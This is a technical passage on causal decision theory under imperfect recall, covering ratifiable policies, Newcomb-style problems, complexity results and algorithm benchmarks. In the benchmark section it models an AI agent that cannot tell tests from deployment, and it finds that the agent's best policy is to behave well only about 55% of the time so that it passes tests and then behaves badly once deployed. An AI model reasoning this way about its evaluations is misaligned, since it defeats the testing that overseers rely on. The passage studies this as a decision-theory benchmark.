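2. **Two or more deviations.** Let L be the longest expected length of play from any starting state under the existing policies, which is finite because play is assumed to end. Everyone follows those policies until the first deviation, so the chance of at least one is at most εL. Play then continues from some state, and the chance of another deviation is again at most εL. The chance of two or more is therefore at most ε²L². Since utilities are bounded, these cases contribute at most a constant times ε².

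3. **Exactly one deviation.** For small ε, the chance that it happens in state s is approximately ε × N(s), where N(s) is the expected number of visits to s. Afterwards everyone follows the existing policies, which makes it a one-shot change. Compared with the control, it gains the value of drawing from π′ in s, minus the continuation value V(s).

Ignoring terms that vanish faster than ε, the total effect is therefore

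ε × Σₛ N(s) × [value of drawing from π′ in s − V(s)].

It remains to connect this to the agent's own policy. When the agent shifts by ε towards action a, dependant j's policy moves by ε × ρⱼ × [τⱼ(a) − Fⱼ(π₀)], plus an error that vanishes faster than ε. Cooper and colleagues show that this error has a similarly negligible effect on expected utility. We can therefore replace π′ with τⱼ(a) and multiply each dependant's terms by its weight. Dividing by ε gives

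slope towards a = Σₛ ρ × N(s) × [value of drawing from τ(a) in s − V(s)],

where ρ and τ belong to whoever acts in s. The agent's probability of being in s is ρ × N(s)/W. Taking W outside the sum leaves the average value of do(a) minus the average value of not deviating, which is the identity.

Theodora's two awakenings show the size of the terms. If she cooperates with probability 0.5 at each, the chance that she cooperates twice is 0.25. If both probabilities rise to 0.51, it becomes 0.2601. Raising either probability alone adds 0.005, so the two separate changes account for 0.01 of the increase. The remaining 0.0001 comes from changing both at once. If the shift were ten times as large, the contribution from the separate changes would be ten times as large, and the contribution from changing both at once would be a hundred times as large.

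This is how an agent can suppose that only one act changes and still correctly evaluate a policy shift that affects every agent whose behaviour depends on it. The evaluation is reliable only for small shifts, so comparing two very different policies requires their ex ante utilities.

### Three ratifiable policies for Dorothea

In the first version of Dorothea's problem, if she cooperates with probability p and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) at each awakening, Dorothea's ex ante utility is

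U(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

The main text omits the square, and without it the best policy would be about 0.79. The appendix includes the square but misprints the constant term as 25/17 instead of 25/12.

With only two actions, the slope towards cooperating is (1 − p) × U′(p) and the slope towards defecting is −p × U′(p), where U′ is the ordinary derivative:

U′(p) = 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2.

The −2 is what Dorothea loses by cooperating herself. The other term is what she gains from Theodora's response, and it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 because F is flat there. So cooperating more is worthwhile only over a middle range of policies.

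A policy that uses both actions is ratifiable only if U′(p) = 0, which happens at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. Always defecting is ratifiable if U′(0) is zero or negative, which it is, at −2. Always cooperating is not ratifiable, because U′(1) is also −2 and would have to be zero or positive. The table assumes that Theodora runs three simulations at each awakening, which makes W = 7 and the lead of cooperating over defecting U′(p)/7.

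| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Theodora's probability | Ex ante utility | Lead of cooperating | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.77 | −0.16 | No |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.75 | +0.14 | No |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

The policy at 0.88 is the best available, and the one at 0.36 is the worst. Always defecting is only a local maximum, better than any policy close to it but worse than the policy at 0.88. Always cooperating has the same ex ante utility as always defecting, but it fails the test because Dorothea could do better by defecting occasionally.

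At 0.36, Dorothea has no reason to prefer either act, so she has no reason to depart from the worst policy she could have. If she expects to cooperate slightly more often, cooperating looks better, and if she expects to cooperate slightly less often, defecting looks better. After any disturbance, an agent who deliberated in small steps, as Skyrms describes, would therefore move away from 0.36, ending up at 0.88 if it started above 0.36 and at 0 if it started below.

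### Why bad policies can pass

If a policy that is best ex ante had a positive slope towards some action, a small shift towards that action would improve it. The best policy therefore has no such slope, so it is always ratifiable. A best policy exists because ex ante utility varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of policies. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that can randomise therefore always has at least one ratifiable policy. It may well have several, and the encyclopedia entry lists how to choose between them as an open problem for causal decision theory.

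The worst policy also passes the test if it uses every action with positive probability. No action can have a negative slope, because a shift towards it would produce an even worse policy. Since the slopes average to zero under the policy itself, they must all be zero.

A simplified version of a game from Tewolde and colleagues shows that a policy can be ratifiable even if tiny changes would improve it. An agent can go left, centre or right. If it goes left, it faces the same choice again, with no memory of the first, and gets 5 if it then goes right. Every other outcome is worth 0. Suppose its policy is always to go centre. Going right once gains nothing, and going left once only leads to a second choice, where it will go centre. The policy is therefore ratifiable, although it is worth 0. Moving 5% of the probability to left and 5% to right would make it worth 5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and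 choosing left and right half the time each would make it worth 1.25. The gain requires two deviations, so it is of order ε² and does not affect the slope.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar failure in which the agent can tell its two decisions apart. It chooses left or right, forgets what it chose, and then chooses again. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that going right both times is worth 2, going left both times is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. An agent who expects to go left the second time should go left the first time, and one who believes it went left the first time should go left again. Going left twice is therefore ratifiable. If the agent could remember its first choice, it could go right and then, knowing this, go right again. For agents with perfect recall, a plan is optimal if no single change could improve it in any situation, including situations the plan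 would never reach.

In other problems, passing guarantees that a policy is best. This is true whenever ex ante utility is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies is always worth at least as much as the corresponding average of their values. If no slope is positive at some policy, then no other policy is better. The second version of Dorothea's problem meets this condition because her utility there is a straight line, 2.1 + 0.8p. The only policy that passes is always cooperating, so it is the best one.

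### Justifying a policy and selecting one

An agent looking for advice may object that a test which approves both 1.68 and 2.19 is of little use. Cooper and colleagues reply that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, not just for the policies. An agent that only wanted the best policy could maximise ex ante utility directly. The harder problem is whether the agent has a causal reason to abandon the policy once it has to act. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist who is sure that the boxes are real has such a reason, and needs a way to bind itself to one-boxing. If its beliefs make one-boxing ratifiable, it can keep to the plan without being bound.

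The requirement that self-locating beliefs not depend on the utilities makes such a justification harder to provide. If Theodora's cooperation were worth 30 to Dorothea instead of 3, the same rule for forming beliefs would have to support whatever policy was then best, and the theorem guarantees that it would. The requirement constrains the beliefs but does not show that they are true.

The reply separates the two tasks, but the justification it offers is weak. Dorothea's beliefs at 0.36 support her policy as fully as her beliefs at 0.88 do, so ratifiability shows only that a policy gives its holder no reason to change a single act. If she picks the policy with the highest ex ante utility and then confirms that it is ratifiable, she has still selected it by ex ante utility alone.

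Some causal theorists have tried to do without ex ante utility. Gallow and David Barnett, according to the encyclopedia entry, propose comparing options by their degrees of ratifiability. When there are two options, an option's degree is how much better it is than the other for an agent who takes it. In the three-simulation model, always defecting has a degree of 2/7 and always cooperating has −2/7, so defecting ranks higher. However, the two policies have the same ex ante utility, and both are worse than the mixed policy at 0.88, so degrees of ratifiability don't measure which policy is best to have.

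### Whether ex ante utility is the right standard

A causal theorist can also deny that a choice should match the ex ante best policy. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes whether an act is rational given the agent's circumstances from whether it is rational once past mistakes count against it. On this view, ex ante utility measures how well the agent prepared for the problem, not the act itself. If Dorothea is certain that she is herself, defecting is better by 2 under every policy, so always defecting is the only policy she can ratify. That policy is worth 2.08 ex ante, 0.11 less than the best policy, and the theorist accepts the shortfall.

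The assassin gives the causal theorist a stronger case. Ex ante utility here means conditioning on the policy, and an assassin who shoots with probability p has the lesion with probability p. His ex ante utility is therefore

p × (1 − 4p) = p − 4p²,

which is greatest at p = 1/8, where it is worth 1/16. The policy he could ratify while certain of being himself, p = 1/4, is worth 0. But part of the advantage of shooting less often is that it is a sign of a healthy brain, and the lesion was there or not before he made any plans.

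Under Generalised Generalised Thirding, the policy of 1/8 is ratifiable. If we treat the lesion as a dependant with a weight of 1, he must give equal probability to being himself and to being whatever determines whether he has the lesion. In the second role, choosing to shoot would give him the lesion, at an expected cost of 4p. The lead of shooting is then

½ × (1 − 4p) − ½ × 4p = ½ × (1 − 8p),

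which is zero at p = 1/8. A forecast made by simulating the agent provides some reason for a belief of this kind, but a lesion does not deliberate or simulate anyone. Nothing in the model of Cooper and colleagues excludes this case.

An evidential theorist can answer that assassins with the 1/8 policy do better on average than those with the 1/4 policy, which is a good reason to want the 1/8 policy. The causal theorist will ask what an assassin with that policy should do now. The assassin knows his chance of having the lesion is 1/8, so shooting is worth 1 − 4/8 = 1/2 and not shooting is worth 0, yet under his policy he refrains from shooting seven times out of eight.

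## Finding ratifiable policies by calculation and by learning

Dorothea's ratifiable policies came from solving one equation in one unknown. A larger problem may have thousands of situations the agent can tell apart, each with its own action probabilities, so an analyst needs a search procedure. When everyone the agent might be is an exact copy, the analyst can use the one-shot test to search, because the values of one-shot changes show which way to adjust a policy that fails the test.

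### One-shot values as gradients

With exact copies, ex ante utility is a polynomial in the action probabilities, because the probability of any course of play is a product of those probabilities and fixed chances. If the absent-minded driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e at each junction, then

U = c² + 4ce.

If we treat c and e as separate variables, the derivative is 2c + 4e for continuing and 4c for exiting. At the best policy, c = 2/3, both derivatives are 8/3. This equals the value of each act at a junction, 8/5, multiplied by the expected number of junctions visited, 5/3. In general, the derivative for an action is the value of taking it once, under Generalised Thirding, multiplied by the expected number of visits to the situation.

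The probabilities in each situation cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions then require every action the policy uses in a situation to have the same derivative, and no unused action to have a larger one. Dividing by the number of visits turns this into the test for ratifiability, so the KKT points are exactly the ratifiable policies, which Tewolde and colleagues call causal equilibria.

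Standard optimisation methods can then search for ratifiable policies. Projected gradient descent (here ascent, since the aim is to maximise) changes each probability by its derivative times a step size, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Regret matching takes each action's derivative minus the policy's average derivative and adds this difference to a running total for that action. The difference equals the gain from a one-shot change to the action, multiplied by the expected number of visits. The method then sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. A variant, regret matching plus, also resets negative totals to zero after every step.

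The table follows a driver who starts by tossing a coin.

| Step | Probability of continuing, gradient method with step size 0.1 | Probability of continuing, regret matching plus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 0.627 | 0.664 |

Regret matching plus overshoots twice and is then almost at 2/3. It has no step size to choose.

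### How hard each search is

Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes by difficulty, and call a problem complete for a class if it is as hard as any other in the class. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects the results for a single agent. An exact solution may need irrational probabilities, so most results concern approximations. At very fine precision, the allowed error can shrink exponentially with the size of the problem. At moderate precision, the running time may grow as a power of one divided by the error.

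| Task | Very fine precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a target utility | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find an evidential equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the actions per situation | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |

NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, though nobody knows a quick way to find them in general. One of Tewolde and colleagues' proofs uses a logic puzzle with clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Chance picks a clause, and the agent sets its three variables one at a time. The agent knows which variable it is setting, but not which clause chance picked. It gets 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A policy worth 1 exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is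 a standard NP-complete problem.

CLS (continuous local search) problems always have a solution, because continuous improvement within a bounded region must come to rest somewhere. Researchers do not expect to find a fast method for solving the hardest of them to very fine precision, but gradient descent is fast enough at moderate precision. The 2023 proof that finding a causal equilibrium belongs to CLS covered only problems with a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any situation it can reach. Without such a limit, dividing by a tiny number of visits can enormously magnify a small error. *Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids the division by measuring the gain from a deviation before play begins.

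In an evidential equilibrium, the agent cannot gain by changing its action at all visits to a situation at once. PLS, or polynomial local search, is a class of problems that have a solution because a series of separate improvements cannot go on forever. One example is dividing a network into two groups by moving one node at a time until no move increases the total weight of the links between the groups. PLS includes all of CLS and is probably larger. If the number of actions per situation has no fixed limit, no polynomial-time method can find an evidential equilibrium, even at moderate precision, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly and without error.

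A causal equilibrium is also easier to check than an evidential one. The value of a one-shot change is an average over actions, so it is enough to test each action separately. An evidential change can do better by mixing actions that are useless on their own, and no simple test for this is known.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* discusses whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. They do if any equilibrium is acceptable. But a causal equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and deciding whether any causal equilibrium reaches a target utility is NP-hard, because the best policy is itself a causal equilibrium. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) found in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that, under some equilibrium concepts, even a single agent can do worse with perfect recall.

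With several players, a causal equilibrium always exists, but a Nash equilibrium may not. Suppose a striker picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours a side, the goalkeeper will go there. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices often don't match, and she would do better to pick one side both times. So neither policy gives a Nash equilibrium. Tossing coins is still a causal equilibrium, because a one-shot change alters only one of her choices, which gains her nothing.

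### The 2026 benchmarks

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight algorithms on 61 problems, the largest of which has a decision tree with about 23 million nodes.

Some of the problems concern testing an AI agent in simulations that it cannot distinguish from deployment. In the simplest example, the tester runs each of up to two tests with probability 4/5, and deploys the agent if it behaves well in all the tests it faces. Otherwise the agent gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 1 for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly. If it behaves well with probability g, its ex ante utility is

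(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g),

where the first factor is the chance of deployment. The best policy for the agent is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth 2 and is also ratifiable, because an agent that passes one test will usually face another and fail it. The benchmark problems add more scenarios and more rounds of deployment.

Other problems involve privacy. An agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable people, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it finds unsuitable. This is like playing Battleship without recording the misses. The remaining problems are random trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

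Gurobi, a commercial solver, is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. The other algorithms look for KKT points. They include two versions of projected gradient descent, AMSGrad (an adaptive gradient method), and four versions of regret matching. Each ran from 12 random starting policies, and the results are medians. A run ended when the policy met the KKT conditions to within one millionth, after 6,000 steps, or at a time limit, usually four hours. The researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 combinations of settings for AMSGrad and kept the fastest, while regret matching needed no tuning.

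| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found | Average rank for convergence (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |

On a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes to find a policy with a value of 10.44, while regret matching found one of the same value in 2.5 seconds. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, regret matching plus took 7 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and gradient descent 45. AMSGrad was faster on the large privacy problems but found worse policies. On one with 2.2 million nodes, it took 23 minutes to reach a value of 15.87, while regret matching took over two hours to reach 16.36.

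Tewolde and colleagues say that regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Where both converged, the reported times mostly differ by a factor of less than twenty, and gradient descent was sometimes faster. Regret matching has a larger advantage on problems where gradient descent ran out of time.

On the problems selected for the main text, the KKT methods found the best policy whenever Gurobi had established which policy was best. The full results include exceptions, such as a random problem with about 12,200 nodes where the best policy is worth 1.00, but regret matching stopped at 0.93 and gradient descent at 0.97.

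Much worse failures are possible. Suppose an agent must choose left or right four times, with no memory, and gets 16 only for the sequence left, left, right, right. The best policy is to toss a coin each time, which has an expected payoff of 1. Unless regret matching starts exactly there, its first step moves to always choosing left or always choosing right. Both policies are worth 0, but changing any single choice improves neither, so it stays there. Gradient descent finds the best policy if it starts close enough. In another constructed case, gradient descent can settle on a policy worth a ninth as much as the one regret matching finds. Anagnostides and colleagues, also in 2026, proved that a form of regret matching plus always reaches an approximate KKT point, while the plain version can take exponentially long.

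### Estimating the values from data

All these algorithms need a full description of the problem. An agent without one has to estimate the value of its actions from experience. MacDermott and colleagues point out that estimating causal values requires randomly assigned actions that the predictor cannot foresee.

Suppose the 75% accurate predictor has forecast the choices of a group of committed one-boxers, and an experimenter then makes a random half of them take both boxes. The average winnings are $750,000 for one box and $751,000 for two, which are the correct values of do(act) for a committed one-boxer. If the predictor had seen the list of assignments and forecast each with 75% accuracy, the averages would be $750,000 and $251,000, as if nobody had intervened. If the predictor had known only that a coin would decide, they would be $500,000 and $501,000. The $1,000 difference would still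 be correct, but the values would be those for an agent whose policy is to toss a coin.

An agent that experiments on itself has the same difficulty, since its experiments are part of its policy. Suppose a learner faces Newcomb's problem every day, with a predictor that reads its current policy but cannot predict its individual acts. If the learner takes one box 95% of the time, the opaque box is full 72.5% of the time, and the learner averages $725,000 when it takes one box and $726,000 when it takes both. If it switches to taking one box 5% of the time, the averages fall to $275,000 and $276,000, so two-boxing still earns $1,000 more.

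Pooling the data across policies reverses the result. After 1,000 days under each policy, the learner has averaged $702,500 on days it took one box and $298,500 on days it took two, because most of its one-boxing happened while the predictor expected one-boxing. To estimate the value of a one-shot change, the learner must compare acts taken under the same policy, for example by giving old data less and less weight.

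### Learning when the environment depends on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where rewards and transitions depend on the learner's policy as well as on the state and the action. It considers value-based learners, which estimate each action's value and favour the actions with the highest estimates.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If its policy converges, so does the environment's response to it. The learner is then in what is effectively a fixed environment, and its estimates approach the values of one-shot changes under that policy. If the policy still used an action that was worse than another, the estimates would come to reflect this and the learner would change its policy, so the policy would not have converged.

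In the daily Newcomb problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable for a learner that always acts at the real boxes, so it can converge only to two-boxing. The result would be different if the predictor simulated the learner and the learner also learned from those simulations, crediting each with that day's real winnings. Its estimates would then average over real and simulated decisions in proportion to how often each occurred, as Generalised Thirding requires. With one perfect simulation a day, the estimated value of one-boxing would exceed that of two-boxing by $499,500, the same figure Neal calculated for a participant unsure which role they are in.

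A ratifiable policy always exists in the setting that Bell and colleagues study, but they show that a learner sometimes cannot reach it, and so never converges. The man whom Death pursues to Damascus or Aleppo is a simple example. Suppose he learns over many lives, and 95% of the time he goes to the city where he estimates his chance of survival is higher, and otherwise to the other city. While he favours Damascus, Death also goes there 95% of the time, so the man's chance of surviving there is only 5%. His estimate for Damascus falls until he switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. He never settles on the ratifiable policy, which is to choose each city half the time.

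A learner whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates might settle there. It can fail in other problems, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its current probabilities. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −4. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time. If the learner plays rock 36% of the time and the other moves 32% each, then paper is worth −0.92, rock −0.96 and scissors −1.12. The learner already plays rock too often, but rock is still better than the average of −1. The learner therefore cuts back on scissors, then plays too much paper, and later too much scissors.

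These swings grow if the learner reacts sharply enough to differences between its estimates. Under the common softmax rule, each move's probability is proportional to e^(estimate/temperature), so a lower temperature means a sharper reaction. When learning is slow, small swings grow if the temperature is below 0.5. Learners often lower the temperature towards zero so that they end up taking only the best actions, but here doing so drives them away from the only policy they could converge to.

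### Later experiments

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues use environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it takes its own behaviour into account, and they propose its average performance across them as a measure of self-reflection.

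The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested in May 2026 is not restricted to ratifiable policies, because it compares whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, with boxes of $1 and $10 and a 75% accurate predictor, always taking one box earns $7.50 on average. A value-based learner that converged would take both and earn $3.50. The infra-Bayesian agent took one box, and it also chose optimally in versions of the Damascus problem and in a coordination game. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in the Newcomb test.

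The same researchers tested learning separately, using two slot machines that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better machine also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead plans for the worst case. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents, including one that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward.

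| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophic loss | Median expected shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case planning protected the agent when a Bayesian's expectations would have been badly wrong, but reduced its reward when the world was usually safe. The machines did not respond to the agent's policy, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could learn a dependence function.

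In principle, a learner could do this by following one policy for a long period, then another, and comparing its average winnings. In the daily Newcomb problem, it would average $725,050 a day while taking one box 95% of the time and $275,950 a day while taking one box 5% of the time. This comparison favours one-boxing, even though two-boxing earns $1,000 a day more than one-boxing within each period. Comparing policies also takes much more experience than comparing acts, because 1,000 days under one policy provide 1,000 observations of acts but show how the predictor responds to only one policy.

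## Where the method fails

The guarantee that the best ex ante policy passes the one-shot test requires that the dependence function be smooth and that each act be a separate draw from a policy. Both conditions are needed to keep the chance of two changes in one run of play to about ε² when the agent shifts its policy by a small fraction ε. If two changes can occur together with probability ε, the best policy may fail the test.

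To check whether the method fails, an analyst can directly compute the slope of ex ante utility as the policy shifts towards an act. The method fails if this slope and the gain from the one-shot change have opposite signs.

### The poisoned wine

Cooper and colleagues use a bottle of wine to show the effect of a jump in the dependence function. The day before an agent receives the bottle, a predictor examines the agent's policy and poisons the wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. If the agent drinks with probability p, the probability of poison is 0 when p = 0 and 1 for every larger p. The ex ante utility is therefore −100p, and the best policy is never to drink.

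The table evaluates a one-shot change for an agent with that policy. In the predictor's role, "drinking" means poisoning the wine.

| Where the agent might be | Chance that this arises | Drinking compared with not drinking |
|---|---|---|
| In the predictor's role | 1 | 0 |
| Holding good wine | 1 | +1 |
| Holding poisoned wine | 0 | −100 |

Poisoning the wine has no effect because nobody will drink it. The only reason not to drink is the situation in the last row, which never arises under this policy.

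Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can make the policy ratifiable. They require beliefs to meet two conditions:

- **Faithful** beliefs give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist. They also imply that choosing an act in that role makes the copy more likely to take it than choosing any other act would.
- **Non-fanciful** beliefs give no probability to a state that the agent's policy rules out.

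An agent with faithful beliefs gives the second row some weight, and one with non-fanciful beliefs gives the third row none. If the agent's beliefs meet both conditions, drinking has a positive lead, whatever the agent believes about the predictor's role. Generalised Generalised Thirding meets both conditions wherever it applies, but it applies only when the dependence function is differentiable.

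An agent that is certain of being itself has no ratifiable policy here. If it has any chance of drinking, the wine is poisoned and not drinking is better by 100, but if it has no chance of drinking, the wine is good and drinking is better by 1. The slope check also detects the problem, because at the best policy, never drinking, the one-shot gain from drinking is positive but the slope towards drinking is −100. If the agent has a small chance ε of drinking, the predictor always poisons the wine, so the agent drinks poisoned wine with probability ε rather than ε².

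An agent holding the bottle would refuse to drink if it gave poison a probability above 1/101, but this belief would be fanciful in an agent that is sure it never drinks. The wine really is safe for an agent with this policy, so the one-shot test seems to be right about it. The weak point is the requirement that the agent have a causal reason, at the moment of choice, to follow the ex ante best policy. An agent that wants the benefit of never drinking has to bind itself in advance.

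The jump may also be unrealistic, since few predictors could detect a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking. If the predictor instead runs N simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks, the probability of poison is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which varies smoothly with p, the probability of drinking. The best policy is then to drink with probability of about 1/(202N), or about once in 20,000 times for 100 simulations, and that policy passes the test. With the original predictor, if the agent cannot rule out drinking by accident, the wine is always poisoned and the test favours not drinking. Neither change helps if the jump is real, as it can be when a rival switches to a different best response.

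### Extending the impossibility result

The theorem concerns beliefs about which state the agent is in. Some rules, such as Lewis's halfing, also change the agent's probabilities for later events. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues extend the result to these rules, provided that the beliefs are faithful and the agent never expects anyone to take an act that their policy excludes. They also allow more flexible transformation functions, which can depend non-linearly on a whole policy, but all of these fail on the wine problem too.

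Another result in the appendix drops both conditions on beliefs but still requires ordinary transformation functions. It uses a problem with two successive choices between 0 and 1, where the utility is 0 for two zeros, 1 for one of each, and u for two ones. A dependant makes both choices, and its probability of choosing 1 is the agent's own probability of choosing 1, rounded down to a multiple of 1/n.

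With n = 10, every policy from 0.5 up to just below 0.6 is best when u is between about −0.22 and 0.18. Self-locating beliefs may not depend on utilities, so the same beliefs have to make both acts equally good for every u in that range. If q is the agent's probability that the other act is a 1, changing the present act from 0 to 1 gains

q(u − 1) + (1 − q),

which is zero for at most one value of u. The two choices can be equally good throughout the range only if the transformation function gives the same result for both. The agent then believes that its choice makes no difference, so every mixed policy passes. A belief rule that approves the best policy in all these problems must therefore approve every mixed policy as well. (The printed proposition omits the condition that the rule always approves the best policy, but the proof relies on it.)

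In this example, the failure does little practical harm. An agent that ignored the rounding and treated the dependant as an exact copy would lose at most 0.02 out of roughly 0.5.

### Two instances that draw alike

The adversarial offer shows why separate draws matter. In one version that Cooper and colleagues use, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. The predictor has already simulated the agent, and the simulated agent has the same policy as the real one. If the simulated agent took a box, the predictor put $3 in the other box. If it took neither, the predictor put $3 in a randomly chosen box.

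| How the two instances choose | Best policy | Its average payoff | Policy that passes the one-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | Take either box with probability 1/2 | $0.50 | The same policy |
| Random draws that always match | Take neither box | $0 | Take either box with probability 1/2, which loses $1 |
| No randomising | Take neither box | $0 | None |

With independent draws, the real agent picks the box with the money half the time, so the average payoff is ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If the draws always match, the real agent always picks the empty box.

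The one-shot test does not reflect this difference. Suppose the agent expects to take neither box. If it is the real agent, each box has an even chance of containing $3, so taking one is worth $0.50. If it is the simulation, its act makes no difference, because the real agent will take neither box. So taking a box has higher expected utility if the agent gives any nonzero probability to being real. If the agent instead expects to choose a box by coin toss, the test treats the other instance's act as a separate toss, and no change of action raises expected utility.

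If the agent shifts probability ε from taking neither box to taking box 1, both acts change together with probability ε, and the agent then loses $1. The slope is therefore −1, which again shows that the positive one-shot gain is wrong.

Giving up ratifiability does not help either. Cooper and colleagues show that whatever the agent expects itself to do, taking the box it is less likely to take is worth at least $0.50 at the real boxes, so it would never choose to take neither. Changing the agent's beliefs about whether it is the simulation could help only if it became certain that it is. The test itself is at fault here because it evaluates a change in one act while ignoring that the other act always matches it.

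One repair is to model the matching draw as a single event that determines both acts. A one-shot change then alters both, so choosing any box loses $1 and taking neither passes. This repair is reasonable if both instances read the same list of random numbers and the analyst wants to know the effect of changing the list. But if the analyst wants to know the effect of changing one machine's output, the repair relies on a link between the acts that a causal theorist denies.

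### The original adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the adversarial offer, in which a profit-seeking seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each. She puts $3 in each box that she predicts he will not buy, so both contain money if she predicts that he will decline. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she cannot foresee. A box he buys contains the money only 25% of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

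A causal theorist buys one anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities, before deciding, that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The expected profit from buying that box therefore appears to be at least ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50. Once he has chosen, he updates on his own act and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

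In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He then loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can justify wanting to bind himself before the prediction but not after it, because he can no longer influence the prediction once it is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. He disagrees with himself only because on Monday he tries to predict what he will do on Tuesday, while on Tuesday he treats the same act as a choice.

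The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which answers a causal theorist who doubts that anyone could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. A causal buyer values the better box at $1.05 or more, but the box he chooses contains 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

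### Coins, indecision and risk

The buyer would do better to choose a box by tossing an unpredictable coin, which earns $0.50 on average and is the only ratifiable option. However, a causal decision theorist who uses his probabilities from before the decision is at best indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a box outright. If he is indifferent, an extra cent in box 1 would be enough to make him choose that box.

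The seller can also respond to the coin. If she sees the buyer toss it and then empties both boxes, tossing it causes him to lose $1, so he goes back to choosing outright and loses $0.25. If she instead leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, no option is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to randomise does better by declining, one who expects to decline does better by buying, and one who expects to buy a particular box does better by buying the other. The best policy in this version is to buy nothing, but it fails the one-shot test.

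In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a causal theory in which an agent should choose an option only if it is best at the time of choice, once the agent has taken its own inclinations into account. On this view, the buyer should decide neither to buy a box nor to decline, so he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that the norms of rationality may then not settle what the buyer should do. Paying $0.20 would be sensible for someone who expects to buy a box foolishly.

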